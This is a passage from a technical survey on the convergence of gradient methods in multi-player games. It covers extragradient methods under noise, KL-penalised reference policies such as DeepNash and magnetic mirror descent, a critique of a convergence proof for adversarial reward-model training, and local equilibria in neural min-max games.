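The guarantees so far mostly assume exact gradients, but real training uses estimates from random samples. In ordinary minimisation, smaller steps reduce the effect of this noise. Near a minimum with positive curvature, each update with step size $\eta$ shrinks the squared distance to the minimum by a fraction proportional to $\eta$, while noise adds an amount proportional to $\eta^2$. Halving the step size therefore roughly halves the squared distance at which the two effects balance.

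Extragradient steps on $xy$ don't have this advantage. Suppose each measurement of the joint gradient contains an independent random error whose squared length averages $V$. A step removes a share $\eta^2-\eta^4$ of the squared distance, and the noise adds $\eta^2(1+\eta^2)V$. The average squared distance settles at

$$\frac{1+\eta^2}{1-\eta^2}\,V,$$

which stays close to $V$ however small $\eta$ is. Shrinking the steps during training doesn't help either, because the contraction shrinks as fast as the noise. The same calculation for the paired negative steps also gives a value close to $V$. Shugart and Altschuler expect their method to be sensitive to noise, since it relies on large movements cancelling to leave a small one, and they leave stochastic gradients to future work.

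Hsieh and colleagues showed in 2020 that this failure occurs even in simple bilinear games, and proposed making the trial step size $\gamma$ larger than the real step size $\eta$. On $xy$, if $\eta$ is much smaller than $\gamma$, each step removes a fraction of about $2\eta\gamma$ of the squared distance, while the noise still adds about $\eta^2V$. The squared distance settles near $\eta V/(2\gamma)$, which goes to zero as $\eta$ shrinks. With $\gamma=0.1$ and $\eta=0.01$, it settles at about $0.05V$, compared with $1.02V$ when both step sizes are 0.1. Progress is slower, though, because each step removes only 0.19% of the squared distance instead of 0.99%. Fasoulakis and colleagues cite Hsieh and colleagues' work as a success for unequal step sizes under noise.

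Sampling can also make extragradient diverge outright. Suppose the game consists of $n$ copies of $xy$, one for each item of data, and each measurement uses one item chosen at random. If the trial and real steps use different items, the trial step changes a different copy from the one being updated, and the update is just a plain step, which spirals outward. The two items match with probability $1/n$. On average, a step multiplies the squared distance in the copy it updates by

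$$1+\Big(1-\frac2n\Big)\eta^2+\frac{\eta^4}{n}.$$

This exceeds 1 whenever there are at least two items. With 100 items, extragradient diverges almost as fast as plain simultaneous play. Using the same item for both measurements solves this example, but not the one with independent errors. Unequal step sizes also work in this example if the real step is less than roughly $2/n$ times the trial step.

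Variance reduction attacks the noise directly. From time to time, the algorithm saves a copy of the weights, $\tilde w$, and computes the exact gradient there using all the data. At later steps it estimates the gradient from a sampled item $i$ by

$$\xi_i(w)-\xi_i(\tilde w)+\xi(\tilde w).$$

If the current weights are close to the saved ones, item $i$ distorts the first two terms in nearly the same way, so most of the error cancels. Chavdarova and colleagues combined this method with extragradient in 2019. They reported that the combination performed about as well on handwritten digits as using all the data at every step, with less computation, and that it made GAN training more stable on standard image datasets. The method relies on a fixed dataset that the algorithm can revisit. Debaters write new transcripts as they learn, so the exact gradient isn't available in the same way.

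The known guarantees for matrix games also get much weaker under noise. Cai and colleagues cite a last-iterate bound of about $1/T^{1/10}$ with noisy gradients, since improved to about $1/T^{1/7}$. Even with the better bound, halving the guaranteed duality gap takes 128 times as many steps, compared with four times as many for the optimistic gradient method with exact gradients.

### Optimistic and extragradient optimisers in GANs

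Daskalakis and colleagues introduced the optimistic method to GAN training in 2018 and first tested it on generating DNA sequences, where it matched the true distribution more closely than variants of ordinary gradient descent. They then used an optimistic version of Adam, the standard optimiser, to train a Wasserstein GAN on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. This gave better Inception scores, a measure of image quality and variety, than ordinary Adam. In 2019, Gidel and colleagues introduced an extragradient version of Adam and another version that needs less computation because it reuses old gradients. They combined these with weight averaging, so their best results are not direct evidence about the latest weights.

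These experiments showed that the methods could help on small images. They didn't measure distance from equilibrium, and the convergence theorems don't cover Adam's rescaled steps or neural network losses.

The best-known image GANs that followed mostly kept standard update rules. StyleGAN2 and R3GAN, for example, used ordinary Adam and relied on gradient penalties for stability, which leaves less instability for a more elaborate update rule to fix. Extragradient would also have doubled the number of gradient computations per step.

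## Does a penalty for leaving a reference policy stop the cycling?

Optimistic and extragradient methods change how the players update their strategies. An engineer can also change the game itself by penalizing each player for moving away from a fixed *reference policy*. A policy is a player's strategy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation and is usually computed by a network. The penalty gives each player's objective the curvature that the game $xy$ lacks.

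Adding a penalty of $\tfrac{\tau}{2}x^2$ for the minimising player and $\tfrac{\tau}{2}y^2$ for the maximising player turns that game into the curved version of $xy$ from earlier, with $\tau$ in place of $\mu$. Plain simultaneous steps converge on it if the step size is below $2\tau/(\tau^2+1)$. The best step size is half this bound, and it divides the squared distance from the equilibrium by $1+\tau^2$ at each step. Each step therefore reduces the squared distance by only about 1% when $\tau=0.1$, but by half when $\tau=1$.

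When the players choose probabilities, the usual penalty is $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $\pi$ is the player's policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference. An entropy bonus, which rewards a player for randomising, is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference, up to a constant. For a player who chooses between two actions with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the penalty's second derivative is $\tau/(p(1-p))$, which is at least $4\tau$ for any reference. In a zero-sum matrix game, the penalties therefore make the symmetric part of the Jacobian positive definite, so the dynamics contract as they rotate.

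Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, prove that a penalty can stop the cycling in games with many moves and hidden information, such as poker. Without a penalty, continuous-time follow the regularised leader keeps returning near its starting point if the equilibrium is interior, as it does in matrix games. With an entropy regulariser and a suitably weighted KL penalty, a measure of the distance to the penalised game's equilibrium falls at least as fast as $e^{-\tau t}$. That equilibrium can differ from the original game's.

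### How far the equilibrium moves

In the example above, the penalty is centred on the equilibrium of $xy$, so the equilibrium stays where it was. Nobody can arrange this without already knowing the answer. If the reference lies at a distance $d$ from the true equilibrium, the equilibrium of the penalised game lies at a distance

$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{1+\tau^2}}\,d.$$

With $\tau=0.1$ the players end up with about 10% of the reference's error, and with $\tau=1$ about 71%.

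Matrix games can behave less predictably. Perolat and colleagues use a lopsided version of matching pennies in which the row player receives 1 if both players choose their first action, 10 if both choose their second, and −1 otherwise. At the Nash equilibrium, both choose their first action with probability $11/13$, or about 0.846. With a uniform reference, the penalised equilibrium solves

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{13q-11}{\tau},\qquad \log\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{11-13p}{\tau},$$

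where $p$ and $q$ are the row and column players' probabilities of choosing their first action. The table gives the solutions, with the duality gap measured in the original game.

| Penalty $\tau$ | Row player's $p$ | Column player's $q$ | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.846 | 0.846 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.832 | 0.858 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.765 | 0.892 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.675 | 0.902 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.431 | 0.632 | 3.19 |

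The penalty pulls both players towards one half, but the column player at first moves away from it. As the row player chooses the second row more often, the second column becomes riskier for the column player, who then chooses it less often. Only a very large penalty overrides this incentive. So the penalised equilibrium isn't simply a blend of the reference and the Nash equilibrium.

At a penalised equilibrium, no player can raise its payoff minus its penalty, so switching to an action $a$ can gain it at most $\tau\log(1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a))$ in the original game. With a uniform reference over $n$ actions, this limit is $\tau\log n$, which is small for a matrix game when $\tau$ is small. For a language model, one action may be a whole reply. If a reply has 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), each with probability 0.6 under the reference, its probability is about $e^{-51}$. With $\tau=0.01$,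 the model could then still gain up to 0.51 by switching to that reply, which is large if winning is worth 1.

### Moving the reference

Perolat and colleagues remove the bias by solving the penalised game, making the solution the new reference, and repeating. In the game $xy$ with $\tau=0.1$, each round leaves about a tenth of the previous error, so two rounds leave about 1%. This is the proximal point method with step size $1/\tau$. That method was impractical because each update required solving an equation in all the weights, but the penalty lets ordinary gradient steps solve that equation. A larger $\tau$ makes each round easier but requires more rounds.

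The convergence proof for matrix games uses the KL divergence from a true equilibrium $\pi^*$ to the solution $\pi_k$ of round $k$. This divergence falls in every round by at least $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi_{k-1})$, so it keeps falling until the reference stops changing. For games with many moves, the theorem requires every equilibrium to be interior, meaning that it gives every action a positive probability. Perolat and colleagues conjecture that the result holds without this condition. The condition excludes an equilibrium in which a debater is always honest, because that debater gives dishonest actions zero probability.

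DeepNash applied this method to Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identity of 40 pieces. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, first illustrate the method on matching pennies. With $\tau=0.2$ and a reference policy that shows heads 99.9% of the time, the players show heads with probabilities 0.896 and 0.263 at the first penalised equilibrium. Using that equilibrium as the next reference gives about 0.47 and 0.39, and a third round gives about 0.48 and 0.50.

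For Stratego, DeepNash used a neural network to approximate each solution over a fixed number of learning steps, then gradually shifted the penalty to the new reference. It learned entirely by playing against itself and did not search ahead during games. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, an online Stratego platform, and ranked third among its players. It also won over 97% of its games against existing Stratego programs.

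These results show that training with a moving reference could produce expert play at a very large scale. They don't show how close DeepNash came to equilibrium, because measuring that requires a best response, which takes too much computation to find in Stratego. DeepNash also relied on other corrections, such as removing actions that the network gave a very low probability.

### Magnetic mirror descent

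Solving a whole game before each change of reference is expensive. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, study a simpler rule called magnetic mirror descent. Each player chooses its next policy by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[q_t(a)]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t),$$

where $q_t(a)$ is the current value of action $a$ and $\rho$ is the reference, called the magnet. The last term keeps the new policy close to the current one. The solution is

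$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\propto\big[\pi_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\tau\eta}\,e^{\eta q_t(a)}\big]^{1/(1+\tau\eta)}.$$

With $\tau=0$, this is multiplicative weights, which never discards old payoffs. A positive $\tau$ makes the exponent less than 1, so every step slightly shrinks the influence of earlier payoffs. If $\tau$ and $\eta$ are both 0.1, a payoff's influence falls to about 37% of its original size after 100 steps.

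For matrix games with a uniform magnet, Sokota and colleagues prove that the last iterate converges to the penalised equilibrium, which economists call a quantal response equilibrium. If $\eta\le\tau/L^2$, where $L$ is the largest payoff in absolute value, each step divides the KL divergence from this equilibrium by at least $1+\eta\tau$. In the lopsided game, $L$ is 10, so with the largest permitted step the divergence is guaranteed to halve within about 70 steps when $\tau=1$ and about 6,900 when $\tau=0.1$. Lowering $\tau$ from 1 to 0.1 cuts the duality gap at the solution from 0.45 to 0.05, but makes the guaranteed rate about 100 times slower.

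Sokota and colleagues tried two ways to reach an unpenalised equilibrium: weakening the penalty over time, and letting the magnet trail behind the current policy. On small poker, dice and board games, both did about as well as counterfactual regret minimisation, the standard method for solving such games, or better, though a refined version of that method performed best. The support for both approaches is experimental. *NashDreamer* (2026), which uses magnetic mirror descent in a system for hidden-information games, reports no known convergence proof for either. It also notes that a fixed magnet leaves the policy exploitable however long training runs.

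Policy gradient methods, the standard way to train a single agent by reinforcement learning, train a network by raising the probability of actions that earned more than expected. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) later proved, in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, that one such method reaches a regularised equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. The guarantee applies to the best iterate, meaning the best policy reached during training, which is not necessarily the latest one.

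### Do ordinary policy gradients work with enough entropy?

Common policy gradient methods already contain the components of magnetic mirror descent. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for example, maximises reward, can include an entropy bonus, and limits how far each update changes the policy. Yet researchers had mostly treated PPO as a weak baseline in games with hidden information. In the 2022 experiments by Sokota and colleagues, PPO with default settings didn't reliably become less exploitable as training continued.

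Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) suspected poor tuning. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, they compared PPO, a variant called PPG and magnetic mirror descent with DeepNash's algorithm and three methods from older families. One of the three trains against an average of past policies, another trains against an equilibrium mixture of them, and the third adapts counterfactual regret minimisation to neural networks.

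The test games were a version of Liar's Dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 million and 27 million distinct situations that a player can face, yet Rudolph and colleagues could compute a policy's exploitability exactly in about 30 to 90 seconds. For each of the seven algorithms on each game, they tried 50 combinations of settings with three random seeds. They then ran the five best combinations again with ten new seeds, for a total of 7,000 runs.

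PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent performed about equally well, and none of the other four algorithms outperformed them. DeepNash's algorithm and the method that trains against past averages matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. Rudolph and colleagues point out that the settings that work in these games use more entropy than is normal for a single agent, which may explain why earlier comparisons missed them.

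The study is strong evidence that well-tuned policy gradients can compete with more elaborate methods. It is weaker evidence about the penalty's effect, because the algorithms differ in many other ways and DeepNash's algorithm also has a penalty. Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of their games are similar, that they tested only one member of each older family, and that every run stopped at 10 million steps, when exploitability was probably still falling.

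### A game between an error-writer and a checker

All of these games are zero-sum. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, claim that penalties also guarantee convergence in a general-sum game between two language models. One is a process reward model, which evaluates each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. The other, the generator, rewrites a correct step of a mathematical solution to introduce an error that the reward model won't detect. An automatic check against the reference solution determines whether the rewritten step is wrong.

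The reward model receives 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one. The generator receives 1 for an error that the reward model accepts, 0 for an error that it catches, and −1 if the rewritten step is still correct. The rewards sum to 0 when the reward model accepts an error and to 1 when it catches one, so the game is not constant-sum. Each player also has an entropy bonus and a KL penalty for leaving its initial policy, both with weight 0.01.

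Both players started from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model. They trained with PPO and optimistic updates, and each took five gradient steps while the other stayed frozen. Half of the reward model's training data was original correct steps, and half came from current and past versions of the generator. On a problem about rolling a die, the generator's errors progressed from miscounting the odd faces to taking a simple average of two probabilities instead of a weighted one.

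Juneja and colleagues then used the reward model to guide four larger models on five mathematics benchmarks. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest reward model trained by other methods, but their published scores average to a gain of about 2.3 points if every benchmark and model counts equally. In a test with one of the four models, accuracy fell from 85.2% to 80.9% without the entropy bonus, to 79.2% without optimistic updates, and to 78.4% without either.

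So both components seem to improve the reward model. But benchmark accuracy doesn't measure distance from equilibrium, and training on errors from past generators may also have stabilised the game.

### Why the convergence proof fails

The proof starts from the fact that the penalties make each player's objective strongly concave in its own strategy. Its next step is that the joint gradient field is therefore strongly monotone, meaning that play contracts in every direction, and it then applies a known theorem about optimistic updates. Strong monotonicity doesn't follow from strong concavity in each player's own strategy, because each player's move also changes the other's gradient.

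Write the objectives as losses, and suppose that all the curvature in each player's own strategy comes from a penalty of strength $\tau$. The game Jacobian is

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}\tau I&A\\B&\tau I\end{pmatrix},$$

where $A$ describes how the second player's strategy affects the first player's gradient, and $B$ describes the reverse. The smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part is

$$\tau-\tfrac12\|A+B^\top\|,$$

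where the norm is the largest singular value. The field is strongly monotone only if $\tau$ exceeds half the norm of $A+B^\top$. In a zero-sum game $B=-A^\top$, so the two blocks cancel and any positive $\tau$ is enough. In a general-sum game they needn't cancel.

For example, suppose both players minimise $xy$, and each pays a penalty on its own variable with $\tau=0.5$. Each loss is strongly convex in that player's own variable, as the proof requires. But $A$ and $B$ are both 1, so the eigenvalues of $J$ are 1.5 and −0.5. Play therefore moves away from the equilibrium at zero from almost every starting point, even with optimistic updates. To prevent this, $\tau$ would have to exceed 1.

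The game between the generator and the reward model may still converge despite the error in the proof. Consider a simplified version in which the generator inserts one particular error with probability $g$, and the reward model accepts that error with probability $a$ but always accepts correct steps. The generator's expected reward is $ga-(1-g)$, and the reward model's is $1-2ga$. The cross-derivatives of the losses are $A=-1$ and $B=2$, so the field is monotone only where the curvature exceeds 0.5. If both probabilities are one half, weights of 0.01 for the KL penalty and the entropy bonus supply a curvature of only 0.08. But the eigenvalues are $0.08\pm1.41i$, so sufficiently small steps would still converge to an equilibrium with this Jacobian. A weak penalty is enough here because the players' interests are sufficiently opposed. A valid proof for the full game would need an argument of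 this kind, since strong concavity alone is not enough.

A repaired theorem would still apply to policies, while training adjusts network weights. A KL penalty that is convex in a policy's probabilities needn't be convex in the weights. Suppose a policy has a single weight $\theta$ and chooses the first of two actions with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. With a uniform reference, the penalty is convex in $\theta$ only while both probabilities are below about 0.82. Beyond that it is concave and eventually almost flat, so its gradient does little to move a nearly deterministic policy back towards the reference.

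Juneja and colleagues partly concede this. In a footnote to their existence theorem, they say that an equilibrium among policies may not correspond to any setting of the network weights, that gradient training may not find it, and that they don't claim to find it. Yet in their convergence theorem, they define the gradient field using the network weights and claim that the updates converge to a unique Nash equilibrium at a linear rate.

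## Where can gradient play end up when the players are neural networks?

Matching pennies is bilinear in the players' probabilities, but a network adjusts its weights, and probabilities change only as a result. Suppose Even has a single weight $\theta$ and shows heads with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, while Odd does the same with a weight $\phi$. Even's expected payoff becomes

$$\tanh(\theta/2)\,\tanh(\phi/2).$$

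If Odd favours heads, this payoff is an S-shaped function of $\theta$. It curves upward when $\theta$ is negative and downward when $\theta$ is positive, so it is neither convex nor concave. The same holds for Odd. Researchers call such a game nonconvex-nonconcave.

Larger networks have the same problem. If a loss were convex in the weights, averaging two equally good settings would give one at least as good as either. But averaging the two equivalent networks in the earlier example gave one that always outputs zero.

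The convergence theorems for monotone games therefore don't apply to the weights. Much of the research on games between neural networks has the more modest aim of finding which kinds of point attract gradient play once it is nearby.

### Local Nash, local minimax and stable points

Let $x$ minimise $f(x,y)$ and $y$ maximise it, and write $f_{xx}$, $f_{xy}$ and so on for the matrices of second derivatives. Both players' gradients are zero at each kind of point below.

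At a *local Nash point*, neither player can gain by making a small change alone. A sufficient condition is that $f$ curves upward in every direction of $x$ and downward in every direction of $y$:

$$f_{xx}\succ0,\qquad f_{yy}\prec0.$$

Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, argue that this is the wrong target for GANs and similar problems, where $y$ is supposed to respond to $x$. They define a *local minimax point*, at which $x$ can't gain by a small change once $y$ has re-optimised nearby. A sufficient condition is

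$$f_{yy}\prec0,\qquad f_{xx}-f_{xy}f_{yy}^{-1}f_{yx}\succ0.$$

The second inequality accounts for $y$'s response to a move by $x$. If $x$ moves by a small $\delta$, $y$'s best nearby response is to move by $-f_{yy}^{-1}f_{yx}\delta$. Together, the two moves change the payoff, to second order, by $\tfrac12\delta^\top(f_{xx}-f_{xy}f_{yy}^{-1}f_{yx})\delta$. So $x$ can be at a local minimax point even if it could gain by moving alone, as long as $y$'s response more than cancels the gain.

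A *stable point* of gradient play is one where every eigenvalue of the game Jacobian has a positive real part. Players who start near such a point and take small enough simultaneous steps converge to it.

Every local Nash point is a local minimax point, and every point that passes the strict test for a local Nash point is also stable. When the players' learning rates are in a fixed ratio, neither the set of local minimax points nor the set of stable points contains the other. Jin and colleagues show that the two sets coincide only in the limit where $y$ learns infinitely faster than $x$, and even then they can differ at points where $f_{yy}$ is singular.

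As the earlier GAN examples showed, a game may have no local Nash point at all. A best choice for a leader does exist whenever $f$ is continuous and the players' choices are bounded, but gradient play may be unable to rest there. Jin and colleagues' example is

$$f=0.2xy-\cos y.$$

If $y$ lies between $-2\pi$ and $2\pi$, the minimising player's best commitment is $x=0$, which limits the payoff to 1. The maximising player's best responses are then $y=\pi$ and $y=-\pi$. But at $(0,\pi)$ gradient descent decreases $x$, and small steps keep $y$ close to $\pi$ even though the best response is now near $-\pi$. When $x$ reaches $-1$, $y$ is about 2.94 and the payoff is 0.39, whereas moving $y$ to about $-3.34$ would raise the payoff to 1.65.

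### Two games that settle at the wrong point

The simplest games that attract play to a point that isn't a Nash equilibrium are quadratic. Take

$$f=-\tfrac12x^2+2xy-\tfrac32y^2.$$

At the origin, $x$ is at its own worst point, since moving in either direction while $y$ stays at zero would lower $f$. So the origin is not a local Nash point. It is a local minimax point, because if $x$ moves to $\delta$, the best response $y=\tfrac23\delta$ raises the payoff to $\tfrac16\delta^2$. The game Jacobian is

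$$J=\begin{pmatrix}-1&2\\-2&3\end{pmatrix},$$

and both its eigenvalues are 1, so simultaneous steps of any size below 2 converge to the origin.

When the players start at $(1,0)$ in continuous time, $x$ first moves away from the origin, to about 1.21. As $y$ rises in response, it reverses $x$'s gradient, and both players return to zero. The same thing may have happened in the trained GANs that Berard and colleagues examined, which settled at saddle points of the generator's own loss.

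The second game is

$$f=\tfrac32x^2+2xy+\tfrac12y^2,\qquad J=\begin{pmatrix}3&2\\-2&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are again 1, so the origin attracts simultaneous play. This time the origin is the maximising player's worst point when $x$ is held at zero, since moving $y$ in either direction would raise the payoff without limit. Play still returns to the origin because $x$ changes quickly enough in response to $y$. As $y$ increases, $x$ becomes negative, which soon makes $y$'s gradient negative and moves $y$ back toward zero.

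The origin is not a local minimax point, because $f_{yy}$ is positive. It would be the solution if $y$ committed first and $x$ responded. If $y$'s learning rate is $\gamma$ times $x$'s, the Jacobian's eigenvalues have sum $3-\gamma$ and product $\gamma$, so the origin repels play when $y$ learns more than three times as fast as $x$.

Because a network has many directions, the two situations can occur together. If the players play both quadratics at once, with separate variables for each, the origin still attracts play at equal learning rates. But the origin is not the right answer, whichever player commits first, because each player is at its own worst point in one of the two games.

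Rotation prevents convergence in $xy$ but causes it in these games. *On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)* (Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry, 2019) traces the effect to the antisymmetric part of the Jacobian. The symmetric part alone would push one player away from the origin, but the antisymmetric part keeps rotating play out of that direction and into one in which it contracts.

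### What better update rules do here

Optimistic steps cure the outward spiral in $xy$, but they can also make unwanted points attractive. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*, prove that for small enough steps, every stable point of plain simultaneous play is also stable under optimistic play, and that optimistic play can have others. One of their examples is

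$$f=\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac12y^2+4xy.$$

The eigenvalues at the origin are $\pm i\sqrt{15}$, so plain steps spiral outward while small optimistic steps converge. Yet $y$ is at its own worst point there, as in the second quadratic.

Having more stable points does not necessarily make a method's results worse. Daskalakis and Panageas also built a random game with five variables per player and a local Nash point at the origin. From 10,000 random starts, optimistic play reached that point 87% of the time and plain play 79.3%. They also prove that plain play almost never converges to an unstable point from a random start, and that the same is true of optimistic play if the matrix of all second derivatives of $f$ is invertible everywhere.

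Play may also settle into a cycle that attracts it from both sides. The circles in $xy$ don't do this, since each starting point has its own. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, get an attracting cycle by adding a small term to the same game:

$$f=xy+\varepsilon\big(\tfrac12y^2-\tfrac14y^4\big).$$

In continuous time, the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate $2\varepsilon y^2(1-y^2)$, so play drifts outward while $y$ is between $-1$ and $1$, and inward otherwise. Averaged over a circle of radius $r$, the rate is $\varepsilon(r^2-\tfrac34r^4)$, which is zero at $r^2=\tfrac43$. On average, play moves outward from smaller circles and inward from larger ones, so it ends up close to a circle of radius 1.15. No point on that circle has both gradients equal to zero.

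Extragradient can still end up in a cycle if its steps shrink over time. With step size $\eta$, its inward pull removes a fraction of about $\eta^2$ of the squared distance to the origin at each step, while near the origin the extra term adds a fraction of about $\varepsilon\eta$. Once $\eta$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$, the outward drift is larger than the inward pull. Hsieh and colleagues prove that simultaneous, alternating, optimistic, extragradient and proximal methods all eventually follow the continuous-time path if their steps shrink at a suitable rate. Each method then converges with high probability to an attracting cycle if it starts nearby.

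A fixed step larger than $\varepsilon$ can make extragradient converge to the origin, but this is no better, because the origin is another point where $y$ is at its worst choice. Both gradients vanish only there, so this game has no local Nash point.

Hsieh and colleagues' second example does have a stable point, near $(0.08,0.41)$, but an unstable cycle surrounds it. Play that starts outside this cycle moves away from it and towards another, attracting cycle. Hsieh and colleagues call the stable point desirable, but $f$ has a second derivative of about $+0.37$ in $y$ there, so the point has the same defect as the second quadratic. Adam and several methods that use second derivatives also failed on these two examples. Whether GAN training runs into such cycles was an open question, and Hsieh and colleagues don't claim that cycles are the main reason GAN training fails.

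### Methods that accept only local Nash points

Mazumdar and colleagues show that several methods built to damp rotation can still converge to points that aren't Nash equilibria. They propose a rule that removes the rotation near a resting point altogether. In its simplest form, the weights $w$ of both players follow

$$\dot w=-\tfrac12\big(\xi+J^\top J^{-1}\xi\big),$$

where $\xi$ is the joint gradient. At a small distance $\delta$ from a point with zero gradient, $\xi$ is about $J\delta$, so the bracket is about $(J+J^\top)\delta$ and only the symmetric part of $J$ remains. For a zero-sum game, that part contains just $f_{xx}$ and $-f_{yy}$. The point then attracts play exactly when both are positive definite, which is the condition for a local Nash point. In the first quadratic, $x$ now moves away from the origin, and in the second $y$ does.

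Inverting $J$ is impractical for a network. The practical version instead trains an extra vector, with one entry for each weight in the two networks, to approximate the inverse's effect. This requires products of the Jacobian with vectors, which take less computation than the whole matrix but more than a gradient, and the extra vector must be trained much faster than the players. The theory also assumes that no eigenvalue of $J$ has a real part of zero where the gradients vanish. In the game $xy$, which violates this assumption, the two terms in the bracket cancel everywhere, so the players never move.

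Even when its assumptions hold, the guarantee is local, so the method can still cycle elsewhere, and it may diverge if the game has no local Nash point. In a single small example, Mazumdar and colleagues trained a GAN on eight clusters arranged in a circle. Their method learned the whole distribution, while plain simultaneous play collapsed.

Rejecting every other point may also be a mistake. In the first quadratic, the origin is the best local choice for a leader whose opponent will respond. An engineer building a verifier to hold up against the best available prover might want to keep a point like that.

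### Strategies hidden behind the weights

Everything so far treats $f$ as an arbitrary smooth function. When networks play a known game, $f$ has more structure, because the weights affect the payoff only through the strategies they produce. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019), in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, study *hidden bilinear games*, whose payoff is

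$$F(\theta)^\top U\,G(\phi).$$

Here $F$ and $G$ are smooth functions that turn each player's weights into a strategy, and $U$ is a payoff matrix.

The one-weight version of matching pennies is a hidden bilinear game. Under continuous gradient play, its probabilities $p$ and $q$ conserve

$$\frac1{p(1-p)}+\frac1{q(1-q)}.$$

This quantity is 8 at the equilibrium and about 10.4 at $(0.8,0.6)$, so play that starts there can never reach the equilibrium. Even's probability of heads swings between about 0.19 and 0.81 forever. Flokas and colleagues prove that play is periodic in every hidden game with two strategies per player and a single mixed equilibrium, provided each player's weights can reach its equilibrium probability by following the gradient. The average probabilities still converge to the equilibrium.

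With more strategies, Flokas and colleagues prove Poincaré recurrence when a separate group of weights controls each probability through an S-shaped function like the one above. Discrete simultaneous steps don't help, because the quantity conserved in continuous time never decreases under them.

If a player's weights can't reach its equilibrium probability, play may stop somewhere else. Suppose Even's network shows heads with probability 0.8 and every small change in its weights lowers that probability, while Odd's shows heads with probability 0.6 and every small change raises it. Even would gain by showing heads more often, because Odd favours heads. Odd would gain by showing heads less often, because Even favours them too, but neither player can make its change with a small step.

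Both gradients are zero at this point, and play returns to it after a small disturbance. It is also a local Nash point in the weights, although the duality gap between the two strategies is 0.8. Flokas and colleagues prove that such spurious resting points can attract play from a set of starting weights with positive volume. A method that finds only local Nash points could still end at this one.

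### When hidden structure restores convergence

The spurious point exists because Even's network can no longer raise its probability of heads. *Exploiting hidden structures in non-convex games for convergence to Nash equilibrium* (Sakos, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2023) rules this out by assuming that a player can always move its strategy in any direction by slightly changing its weights. Formally, the matrix of derivatives of the strategy with respect to the weights has full rank everywhere.

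They recount that the first positive results, for two-player games that are convex-concave in the strategies, held only in continuous time. Their own method gives a usable algorithm for any number of players, as long as the hidden game is monotone. It rescales each gradient to cancel the distortion that the network introduces. If a player has one weight $\theta$ and its strategy is $s(\theta)$, the weight follows

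$$\dot\theta=-\frac{1}{s'(\theta)^2}\,\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial\theta},$$

where $\ell$ is the player's loss. By the chain rule, the strategy then changes at the rate $-\partial\ell/\partial s$, exactly as if the player had adjusted it directly.

The strategies therefore behave as they would in the hidden game, including any failure to converge. In matching pennies, rescaling turns the distorted loops back into circles. For hidden games that are merely monotone, Sakos and colleagues prove only that a kind of average converges, at a rate of $1/\sqrt t$. If the hidden game is strongly monotone, the latest weights converge too, at a rate of $1/t$ with noisy gradients and geometrically with exact ones. A penalty on the strategies, like those in the previous section, could add the curvature that a merely monotone game lacks.

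The full-rank assumption may hold at the start of training and fail later. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, prove that it holds throughout training when each player is a network with one hidden layer, smooth activation functions and random initial weights. The payoff is strongly convex in one network's outputs and strongly concave in the other's, and the outputs interact only through a bilinear term. If the hidden layers are wide enough, plain alternating gradient steps reach an approximate Nash equilibrium with high probability, and the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required.

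At random initial weights, a very wide layer can move its outputs in every direction, so a player's gradient can't vanish while that player still has much to gain. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis then bound the total distance the weights travel during training and show that it is too short to destroy this property. Their proof requires the width to grow with the cube of the number of training examples, so doubling the data requires eight times the width. Proofs for ordinary minimisation need only proportional growth.

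### Which assumptions could a large network meet?

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis mention debate and prover-verifier systems among their motivations, but their theorem is far from covering either. A pretrained language model has many layers and doesn't start from random weights. The proof relies on weights moving only a little during training. This may also happen in fine-tuning, but nobody has shown that the weights stay close enough to their starting values for the proof to apply.

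A hidden convex-concave structure is plausible for some debates. If the judge is frozen, each debater writes a single reply, and the rewards are constant-sum, the expected reward is linear in each debater's probabilities over whole replies. A KL penalty on those probabilities adds curvature. The prover-verifier game is general-sum, so its hidden game might not be monotone.

The theorems also assume that each player has its own weights, but the debaters that Kenton and colleagues trained shared weights. Using two networks would meet this assumption but require more memory.

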